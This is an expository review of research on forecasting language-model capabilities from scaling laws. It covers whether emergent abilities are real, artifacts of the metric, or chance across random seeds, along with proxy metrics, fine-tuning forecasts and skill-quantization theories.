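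In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) returned to the full list of 46 tasks and examined each one separately. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. Only 18 tasks (39%) qualified. On the other 28, scores either fell as models improved, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend or rose suddenly after a flat stretch. The researchers sorted the tasks by the shape of the curve and gave no numerical cutoff for a close fit, so others might get a somewhat different count.

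The 39% figure mainly measures how often a forecaster can extend a straight line, in models that are small by today's standards. It does not show that loss determines capability for only 39% of tasks. A task whose scores follow an S-shaped curve exactly would count as irregular here, even though two models with equal loss would have equal scores. MMLU in Du and colleagues' experiments would probably count as irregular for the same reason. On a noisy task, however, models with almost the same loss do get different scores.

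The pattern can also depend on which text is used to measure loss, a choice that seems unimportant. To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure their loss on the same text. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama, using their scores on CoQA, a conversational question-answering test. The RedPajama models seemed better than C4 models with the same loss on C4, but worse than C4 models with the same loss on a collection of computer code.

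Whether a trend appears also depends on the details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' experiments but followed a clean trend in another project, which used a different number of answer choices, among other changes. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other project found no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie, Hu and Cho say that their results describe current practice and that better methods may make such forecasts more reliable.

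*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion without using loss as an intermediate step. It reports that, at a fixed number of training tokens per parameter, the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in training compute.

Such a law can be smooth and still produce what looks like a sudden gain. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computation halves the logarithm of accuracy. Accuracy that started at 1% would then rise to 10%, 32% and 56% with successive increases. A forecaster who could measure the first two accuracies precisely might predict the others, but would have no trend to fit if every existing model did no better than guessing.

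### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Many of these benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, whose scores depend on the wrong answers as well as the right one. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the problem through how a score is calculated, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

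The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer out of everything it could write. Converting this logarithm into a probability does not change how models rank. The evaluator then keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The option with the highest probability becomes the model's answer, which counts as right or wrong.

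For each question in ARC-Challenge, Schaeffer and colleagues measured the correlation between the model's score and its training compute. When the score was the logarithm of the probability, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the rescaling, only 40% were above 0.75, and the last step reduced the correlations further. Using the Brier score instead did not help, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

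If a model assigns 40% probability to the right option and 20% to each of the other three, it answers correctly, but if it still assigns 40% to the right option and 50% to a wrong one, it answers incorrectly. Forecasting the probability of the right answer is therefore not enough to predict the score.

A model's answer can change from right to wrong even as its loss on the right answer falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a question asks for the capital of a country and lists four of its cities. An early model gives the capital a probability of 1% and each of the other cities 0.5%, because much of its probability is on words that are not cities. A later model gives the capital 20%, the country's largest city 25% and the remaining two 5% each. Its loss on the right answer is 1.6 nats, down from 4.6, but it now picks the largest city instead of the capital. Schaeffer and colleagues found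 that the probabilities of right and wrong options do tend to rise together as computation increases.

When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effects on the score do not simply cancel out over many questions, because each effect depends on whether either option was close to overtaking the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of every wrong option separately for each question. They are unsure whether this is feasible, because those probabilities can vary by several orders of magnitude even when the probability of the right answer is fixed.

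But wrong options do not seem to explain the threshold at a loss of 2.2. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the probability of the right option on MMLU and C-Eval also began to improve only near that loss. GSM8K has the same threshold, although models have to write the answer instead of choosing from options.

### Measuring something closer to the task

If average loss on general text is too crude, a forecaster can look for a measure that is more specific to the task but still changes while the model is failing at it. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, give the model a complete expert-written solution to a problem and record the probability it assigns to each token. A model that cannot solve the problem by itself may still assign high probability to the crucial steps.

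They calculate ten quantities, such as the loss, how often the model ranked the expert's token first, and how uncertain the model was. They then average each quantity in eight ways, for instance by giving more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model is uncertain. This produces 80 proxy metrics from a single pass over the solution.

Patel and colleagues tested the method on 18 models from six families, using six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. Three other language models supplied the expert solutions. The researchers used the models' scores on four benchmarks to learn how to combine the metrics, then predicted how the models would rank on the other two. The predicted rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the true scores, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text.

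The comparison is somewhat unfair because loss was not fitted to other benchmarks. The best single proxy metric, chosen with the same information, reached 0.54. The models also came from different families and had different further training, so the low figure for loss doesn't contradict the perplexity-capability correspondence, which applies only to models with the same pretraining data. But someone choosing between existing models usually faces this kind of mixture, for which loss on general text is a poor guide.

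Other results are closer to forecasting. Patel and colleagues used tiny models of 4 million to 90 million parameters to rank 25 collections of training text by how well a 1-billion-parameter model would perform after training on each. Their ranking was as good as one based on testing small models directly, and it took about 10,000 times less computation. They also predicted a model's accuracy later in training, over an 18-fold increase in computation, with about half the error of forecasts based on loss or computation alone.

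*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also rejects the assumption that average loss contains all the relevant information. It trains a separate network to predict a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and the probabilities it assigns to individual tokens of validation text. Two models with the same average loss can differ in which tokens they predict well, and the network can use that difference.

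These methods might help the analyst whose models all score 25%. Proxy metrics could show that her models are getting better at following expert solutions to exam questions, even while their answers are no better than guesses. To predict when the scores will rise, she would still need to know how proxy metrics translate into accuracy, and she can't learn that from models that all score at chance. She could use the relation from another task that models have already learned, but she would have to assume that the new task behaves the same way.

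## Are sudden gains real, an effect of the metric, or chance?

When all the models tested score at chance, an analyst has no trend to extend. If a larger model then scores much higher, it may have learned something that the smaller models had not. Or the models may have been improving all along in a way that the test couldn't detect. Or the larger model's training run may have been lucky, and another run of the same size would have failed. Researchers have found evidence for all three explanations, though for different tasks.

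### The jumps of 2022

Much of the evidence that started the debate came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2023), the paper that introduced it, proposed two measures of how scores change with model size. Both divide the difference between the highest and lowest scores by a typical change from one model size to the next. For the typical change, "linearity" uses the root of the mean squared change, and "breakthroughness" uses the root of the median squared change. One huge step raises the mean but hardly affects the median, so breakthroughness is high when nearly all the improvement comes at once. For example, scores of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 give a value of 4 on both measures, while scores of 1, 2, 1, 2 and 40 give a linearity of about 2 and a breakthroughness of 39.

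The paper reports that tasks with breakthroughs often involved several steps or components, or had brittle metrics.

Wei and colleagues collected the best-known examples of sudden gains. On a BIG-bench task that combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion, and its earlier Gopher, with 280 billion, did much better. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, the smaller versions of Gopher scored at chance and the largest scored more than 20 percentage points above it.

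Some of these jumps are less sudden than they look on a graph. The comparison included no Gopher model between 7 and 280 billion parameters, and the 280-billion-parameter model took about 43 times as much computation to train as the 7-billion one. The corresponding increase for Chinchilla was about 66-fold. Accuracy could have risen steadily between these model sizes without anyone observing it.

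The size at which a jump occurs also depends on more than the task. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models scored near chance, but a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance despite being less than half their size and trained with less computation. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this.

### Ten tokens, all of them right

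In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that many of these jumps are due to how researchers score the answers. They define an "emergent ability" as a change in a model's outputs that is both sharp and unpredictable as the model grows, and they doubt that the published examples qualify.

The argument assumes a scaling law in which a model's loss on each token of the right answer falls smoothly with size. The probability p that the model gets a token right then rises smoothly, because p = e^(−loss). Suppose the answer is ten tokens long and the model scores a point only if all ten are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, it scores the point with probability p¹⁰.

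| Probability that each token is right | Loss per token (nats) | Expected number of wrong tokens | Probability that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two wrong tokens on average but adds less than 3 points to the score. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 also removes two wrong tokens on average but adds 32 points. Someone who sees only the score would conclude that the model suddenly learned the task, even though the number of wrong tokens fell steadily.

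A small test makes this worse. With 100 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 0.1% has about a 90% chance of getting them all wrong and appearing unable to do the task.

The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a mistake in carrying can make several digits wrong at once. When errors occur together like this, the probability that a whole answer is right is higher than p¹⁰. The curve is then less steep, but it can still bend sharply.

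Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps even without long answers, because the score on a question changes from 0 to 1 as soon as the model ranks the correct option above all the others.

### The same answers under another metric

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only fully correct answers, accuracy on the longer answers jumped. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. Under this metric, the models improved smoothly with size.

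They also generated more test questions. On the larger test, even the smallest model scored above chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. These experiments are the strongest part of the case because they show on real models that both the metric and a small test can hide progress.

Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't query most other models with claimed emergent abilities, so they analysed published results from BIG-bench. More than 92% of the emergent BIG-bench abilities on one of Wei's lists appeared under two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match. That percentage is hard to interpret by itself, because if most tasks in the collection use those two metrics, most jumps will occur under them whatever the cause.

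Changing the metric on the same task is a better test. Schaeffer and colleagues could do this for LaMDA because its outputs were available, and the jumps in its multiple-choice scores disappeared when they used the Brier score instead. But a Brier score can improve without the model getting better at picking the right option, as it did on MMLU above a loss of 2.2. The LaMDA result is therefore weaker evidence of hidden progress than the smooth improvement in edit distance.

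Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. This proves that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created all the jumps in language models.

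Wei and colleagues had considered the objection a year earlier and thought it incomplete. The jumps remained when they rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU, which counts the short word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer. Schaeffer and colleagues have a good reply. In their simulations, BLEU also falls steeply when the error rate per token rises from 5% to 10%, so a metric can give partial credit and still be far from linear.

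Wei and colleagues also found that, on three tasks where models had to write the answer, the loss on the right answer was already falling in small models but began to fall faster at about the same scale at which accuracy jumped. This is harder to attribute to the metric, because loss has no cutoff and doesn't require every token to be right. The threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU also remained under continuous measures, and Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a jump in the probability of the right answer on MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

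Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, which is a narrower claim than their title might suggest. They explicitly do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less cautious in an article by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), where he said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

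### When the whole answer matters

Exact match is often the right metric for the person using the model. A bank account number with nine correct digits out of ten is useless or worse, and a program with one wrong line may not run. A rise in exact match from 3% to 35% really changes what the model can do for these users, even if its error rate per token fell smoothly. Snell and colleagues make this point about practical and policy decisions in general. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric depends on what people want, and say they know of no studies on whether human judgments of quality have such thresholds.

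The arithmetic shows that exact-match accuracy can jump without a sudden change inside the model. It doesn't follow that the jump in accuracy is unreal, and still less that anyone could have predicted it.

A forecaster who accepts the objection could extrapolate the probability of getting each token right and then convert it into accuracy. This is better than extrapolating from accuracy scores of zero, but it is difficult for long answers because small forecast errors compound. If the true probability per token is 0.99 and token errors are independent, a 100-token answer is right 37% of the time. A forecaster who predicts 0.98 will expect 13%. If token errors are not independent, the conversion is also uncertain.

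Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes tens of thousands of combinations in which to look for a jump. Some would show one by chance even if every model improved smoothly. Most published curves also include only one training run at each model size, so we can't tell from them how much the results depend on chance.

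### The same model, hundreds of times

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of chance directly by training small transformers repeatedly with different random seeds. In the counting task, the model received two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and had to write every number from the first to the second. It trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and then had to produce sequences of 60. In the addition task, it trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. Each model size had 250 seeds for counting and 200 for addition.

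At many sizes, some runs handled the longer inputs well and others failed almost completely, with few in between, although the runs differed only in their seed.

A small calculation shows how this can look like emergence. Suppose the chance that a training run succeeds rises across four model sizes, from 10% to 30%, 60% and 90%, and that a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 0%. The average score over many runs then climbs steadily, from 9% to 27%, 54% and 81%. But a researcher who trains only one model of each size will see a single jump from 0% to 90% about seven times in ten. The probability that this jump appears at the second size is 15%, at the third 34% and at the fourth 23%. Laboratories that run the same experiment could therefore report different thresholds for the same ability.

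Zhao and colleagues found much the same. On the counting task, performance jumped in the most abrupt seed but rose almost in a straight line in another. On addition, the most common score jumped at a certain size, but the average score and the fraction of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose more gradually.

One change was abrupt even in the full set of runs. Two-layer networks hardly ever succeeded at the longer additions, but a cluster of three-layer runs was highly successful. Zhao and colleagues interpret this change as marking the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs still failed at sizes just above the minimum, so an observer with one run per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

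The metric objection doesn't account for these clusters. Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer, averaged over all test questions. The two clusters remained clearly visible for addition, while for counting the failures were more spread out. They chose the largest loss because averaging over all tokens would hide rare errors. This makes the measure strict, but it has no cutoff that could split one group of similar models into two.

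Luck can even make a larger model look worse. On the counting task, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the networks became wider, because the chance of a successful run fell for a while. Among the successful runs, accuracy improved throughout.

### Perfect at 30, failing at 60

The most relevant result for learning theory comes from the smallest counting models, which had a single layer. They learned to count sequences of the training length almost perfectly, but all of them failed on sequences of length 60, regardless of width or seed.

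These models have nearly zero error on fresh examples from the training distribution, so their generalization gap and excess risk, measured as error rates, are also nearly zero. But they cannot count beyond the lengths they have seen, and no improvement in these classical measures could have fixed that, because there was almost nothing left to improve. Deeper networks trained on the same data could learn a method that works at both the training lengths and longer ones. The difference in method affects accuracy only on inputs that have probability zero in the training distribution.

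Another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments has the same structure but uses English grammar. A model has to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The correct rule is to move the main auxiliary verb to the front, but a simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary, gives the same result on every question in the training data. The two rules differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The correct rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the simpler rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

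The researchers trained 80 models of each type. Most six-layer models got every new question of the second kind right, and some got every one wrong. A test made of ambiguous sentences could not have separated the two groups, since a model following either rule would score about 100% on it. Most three-layer models scored around 70%, so they had not learned either rule consistently. In this experiment, a larger network was more likely to follow one of the two rules, but the seed affected which one.

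### Eighty versions of Qwen

Training large language models hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 random initializations for each mixture.

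When 5% of the mixture was MMLU questions, nearly all the models scored close to 0%. When it was 10%, they split into one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 models scored at about the level of random guessing or better. A larger version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level at 10%.

On a four-choice test, a score of 0% means that the model isn't giving valid answers, and 25% is what guessing would achieve. The clusters therefore mostly separate models that had learned the answer format from models that hadn't. If having the capability means scoring above chance, many models in the higher cluster didn't have it. The 80 models also shared nearly all their pretrained weights, so we can't infer from them how much 80 complete pretraining runs would vary.

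In this experiment, the models' loss on MMLU answers also fell into more than one cluster, which a statistical test confirmed, so the split was not just due to counting answers as right or wrong. But the distribution of their loss on training text had a single smooth peak, so one could not tell from a model's training loss alone which cluster it belonged to.

### Which earlier tokens to use

Zhao and colleagues compared models at the end of training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when an ability appears during training and what changes inside the network at that time. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, which are available with ten seeds per size and copies saved throughout training.

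One of their tasks was to continue a sequence that had already appeared in the prompt. They counted the ability as present if the model gave the right next token the highest probability. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten models had it by the end of training. Some of the smaller ones never acquired it. Larger models acquired it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely among models of the same size. The probability of the right token typically stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model.

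To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much weight the prediction at one position gives each earlier token. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly over the earlier tokens. Afterwards, some concentrated it on the token immediately before the current one, and others on the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Together, these two attention patterns are enough to continue a repeated sequence.

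The researchers then took the copy of the model saved just before the jump and replaced the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads with those from the later copy, leaving everything else unchanged. The probability of the right token rose to roughly the later copy's level. The earlier copy could therefore already do much of the processing but was applying it to the wrong tokens. The researchers found similar results on three other tasks, including one where the model has to work out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something.

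This is good evidence of a real change in the network, but it has limits. The researchers selected the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, so the selection itself accounts for some of the recovery. Most of the analysis uses one prompt per task, although they report that the findings hold with several. For most of training, the saved copies are 1,000 steps apart, so a change that looks instantaneous could have taken hundreds of steps.

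They also studied why such patterns might be hard to learn. In a synthetic task, the model sees 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each new bit indicates whether three particular positions in the original contain an odd number of 1s, and the model has to discover which three. Finding only two of them doesn't improve its predictions, because the bit in the third position can reverse the answer.

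During training, the loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped as the model learned which positions were relevant to one output bit. Averaged over all 16 bits, the curve looked smoother. When the researchers built the correct positions into the attention patterns, the model learned the task almost at once. Patterns with very few or very many relevant positions were always learnable, but those in the middle became harder as the input grew, and with 32 bits the models couldn't learn them. One likely reason is that the middle cases have many more possible combinations. There are 16 ways to choose one position out of 16, 560 ways to choose three, and 12,870 ways to choose eight.

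A sudden improvement on one kind of prediction can therefore be real even when the total loss is smooth, because the total loss averages over many predictions that improve at different times. It is an open question whether this also explains the much larger jumps of 2022. The models in these experiments had at most 410 million parameters, and their tasks were far simpler than MMLU.

### Forecasting from fine-tuned models

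If a jump comes from something inside the network, a forecaster may be able to detect it before it appears on the ordinary test. Snell and colleagues proposed doing this with fine-tuning, because a model that scores at chance when prompted may score above chance after further training on examples of the task. They found that with fine-tuning, scores start to rise in weaker models than with prompting alone, and in still weaker models when there are more training examples.

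They describe performance by a flat line followed by a slope:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, A is the steepness of the slope, and E is the loss at which scores begin to rise. They fine-tune models on different amounts of data, D, and fit a second formula to the results:

E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + C.

The constants k, α and C describe how the starting point moves with the amount of data. The forecaster then extrapolates the curve down to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. The resulting value of E is the forecast for models without fine-tuning.

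Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, a series of open models, using MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if sentences are grammatical. They fitted the formulas to saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter version, which had essentially no skill at these tasks, and compared the forecasts with the results of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four tasks, the predicted starting point, measured in loss, was within 0.1 nats of the true one.

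They then removed the best of the small models to see how early a forecast could succeed. The table shows how much training computation the first model with each ability took, as a multiple of what the models behind the earliest successful forecast took:

| Task | Computation needed for the ability, relative to the models used in the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
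| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

This is progress on a problem that had no known solution, but the forecasts extend only a short way ahead. Predicting that PaLM would pass the Word in Context test, which GPT-3 failed, would have required a forecast across an eightfold increase in training compute. An error of 0.1 nats can also change the predicted model size by a factor of about two, as in the earlier invented example.

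Researchers already knew that larger models could do all four tasks, so the tests don't measure how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. The method also requires training examples for the task, and there would be none for an ability that nobody has thought of. Snell and colleagues expect fine-tuning to be less effective when a task combines many different skills.

Snell and colleagues made one forecast for an ability that no model in the series had. The three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. The researchers used fine-tuning results to predict that a model trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because no such model existed.

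These forecasts express the starting point as a value of pretraining loss, but they estimate that value from the fine-tuned models' scores, because it can't be determined from loss alone.

### Forecasting a single run

Another kind of forecast is about a single model during its training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, predicts when a small transformer will learn to continue repeated sequences, the ability Baherwani and colleagues also studied. Earlier research had shown that attention heads that attend to the previous token form before this ability does, so Howe uses their formation as an early sign that the ability will appear.

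He trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds, on an artificial language with many repetitions. They acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, which is about 15% of the training up to that point. Runs with earlier alarms almost always acquired the ability earlier (the rank correlation was 0.977). A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps.

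Howe fixed the rule in advance and applied it to new runs. The rule predicted that the ability would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, which was correct for all 10 runs of a wider model and for 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language.

Unlike Snell and colleagues, he also tested for false alarms, using models that could not acquire the ability because their training data contained no repetitions or they had only one layer. The alarm did not go off in these runs. He then designed a language in which attention to the previous token is useful for another reason. With this language, the alarm went off in all 10 runs where the model could never learn to continue repetitions. Requiring an early improvement in behaviour as well as the change in the heads removed these false alarms.

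The fixed delay depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of the update steps, more than doubled it. Howe replaced it with a proportional rule, in which the ability appears at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. The rule held in all five runs of a further test, but it is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, the interval is 1,375 steps wide, compared with a range of 1,750 steps across all 30 original runs. Someone who already knew that range would learn fairly little from the alarm. The rule is more useful when the settings change, since the ability then appears at very different times.

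Howe acknowledges that this is far from practical use. The timed forecasts cover one ability, in two-layer networks, on artificial languages. In public language models from three families, the previous-token heads formed before the ability, but copies of the models were saved too far apart in training to time it precisely. The method also requires knowing which internal change comes first. Researchers know this for repetition because they have studied it in many models that already had the ability. For most capabilities that people would want a warning about, nobody has identified such a precursor.

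## Can a theory derive new capabilities from falling loss?

If a theory could derive new skills from falling loss, forecasters would not need to find a separate precursor for each ability. Two theories from 2023 are attempts at this. The quantization model treats a smooth loss curve as the sum of many small drops, each of which comes from learning a new skill. A theory by Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal implies that as a model's loss falls, it must get better at ever larger combinations of skills, including combinations that never occurred in its training text.

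### Skills that a model learns whole

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from three hypotheses:

- Predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't.
- Models learn the most useful quanta first.
- The frequencies of the quanta follow a power law. Text requires the k-th most common one with a probability proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant.

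Suppose also that every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever the text requires it. A model that has learned the first n quanta still pays for all the others, so its excess loss is proportional to the sum of their frequencies:

excess loss ∝ Σ k^(−(α+1)) over all k > n, which is approximately n^(−α)/α.

The loss therefore follows a smooth power law even though every step is a jump. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size. If a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum, n grows as the amount of data raised to the power 1/(α+1).

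If α = 0.5, going from 100 skills to 400 multiplies the excess loss by 4^(−0.5), or one half, and takes 4 times as many parameters and 8 times as much data. The larger model has 300 skills that the smaller one lacks, but we can't tell from the loss curve which skills those are. If we replaced every skill on the list with a different one of the same frequency, the curve would be identical.

### Parity tasks and language models

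Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on an artificial task that satisfies the third hypothesis by design. The input is 100 random bits and a marker for one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask is to determine whether three particular bits contain an odd number of 1s, much like Baherwani and colleagues' synthetic task. The subtask frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4.

A small network's loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, roughly in order of frequency, with the most common subtasks first. The average loss fell smoothly. The exponents did not quite match the theory. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45 because the networks learned rare subtasks sooner than expected. The experiment shows that many sudden drops can add up to a smooth scaling law, but not that this happens in language, since the researchers chose the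 subtasks and their frequencies.

For language, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of several sizes on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes, which they attribute to most tokens depending on more than one quantum. This explanation makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because enough small jumps can approximate any smooth curve. They concede that it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth, and that with only one training run per size, a sharp drop on a single token could be noise. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) divided a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

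Michaud and colleagues also tried to list the quanta of the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and grouped those with similar gradients. Two tokens have similar gradients if training on them would change the weights in similar directions. Many groups had a recognisable theme, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.

If the groups are quanta, their sizes should follow a power law whose slope depends on how fast the loss falls with model size. The expected slope was −1.08 and the measured slope was −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2. But on the parity task, where the slope was known to be −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. In most groups, the model predicted the same token every time, and word frequencies in ordinary text follow a power law with a slope near −1 anyway. The rough agreement is therefore weak evidence that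 the groups are quanta.

Even the number of new skills is uncertain, because it depends on the exponent α. Michaud and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.083 to the mean loss of the Pythia models, and at that value a model would need about 4,200 times as many skills to halve its excess loss. The Chinchilla formula first subtracts an estimated floor from the loss, and its original version has an exponent of 0.34 for model size. At that value, the model would need fewer than 8 times as many skills.

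### When someone knows the frequencies

Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast a capability if they could estimate how often it helps to predict the training text. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024), Nam, Fonseca and colleagues showed that this works for parity tasks. They adjusted one constant to fit a network learning a single skill, then predicted when a network learning five skills would acquire each one.

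In the formula, the time it takes to learn a skill is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency. With α = 0.6, the second skill takes about 3 times as long as the first, and the fifth about 13 times as long. The predictions captured the order and the S-shaped rise of the later skills, and similar calculations worked when the amount of data or the width of the network was varied instead of training time. This method forecasts abilities that have not yet appeared, but it requires knowing the frequency of every skill.

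The quantization model also assumes that skills are independent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes an alternative, the Domino model, in which a network learns skills one after another, so the number of skills grows in proportion to the training steps. In the example with α = 0.5, going from 100 skills to 400 takes 4 times as many steps under the Domino model and 8 times as many under the quantization model. The paper says that the Domino model's exponents seem closer to published scaling laws, but doesn't claim that the model fully describes those laws. Both models produce a power law, so the smooth shape of the loss curve doesn't show which is right.

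*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the quantization model to training runs that repeat a limited amount of text. Repeating text doesn't add examples of new rare skills, so model size and the amount of unique text together limit how many skills a model can learn. The resulting law predicts loss better than it could predict abilities, because it too contains only the number of skills.

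*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) provides better evidence about the order in which real language models learn. Liu, Sun and colleagues wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital, and 38 that combine simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested saved copies of nine models on these tasks. The models came from four families and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters.

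Models from different families reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic was among the last. Most combined tasks came after their components, which suggests that skills depend on one another. The order was not consistent when the researchers measured progress relative to each model's own best score, and the absolute timing varied between models.

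Liu, Sun and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a combined task would develop, without testing the model on that task during training. They used the learning curves of tasks with similar internal representations, and the predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. But they computed each representation only from prompts the model had answered correctly, and there would be no such prompts for a task that no model can do yet.

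### Texts as combinations of skills

Arora and Goyal's *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) starts from the observation that understanding even one sentence takes several skills. Their example is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who feared violence, a reader has to resolve a pronoun, understand "because" and know something about councils and demonstrations. A model that gives each group a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on this question. All of that is excess loss, because a human reader is certain of the answer.

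The theory makes three main assumptions:

- Every text requires k skills, which nature draws at random and independently from a long list. We can picture a graph with skills on one side, texts on the other, and a line from each text to each of its skills.
- Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a text, and the average loss on these questions stays close to the model's excess loss on ordinary text.
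- Excess loss falls with scale, as the scaling laws describe.

The theory defines a model's error rate on a skill as its error rate on texts that require that skill. A mistake on a text counts against every skill the text requires, so the theory doesn't need to specify what a skill is or how skills combine.

Let θ be the fraction of texts on which the model makes a mistake. Arora and Goyal allow these texts to be anywhere in the graph, so in principle all the mistakes might involve the same few skills. The random lines limit this, because each of those texts also requires other skills. Their theorem guarantees that at least a fraction 1 − a of the skills have an error rate of at most b × θ whenever

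k × KL(ab‖a) > H(θ)/θ.

This is a shorter way of writing their condition, with b above 1 and ab below 1. H(θ) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability θ, and KL(ab‖a) is the divergence between two such events with probabilities ab and a.

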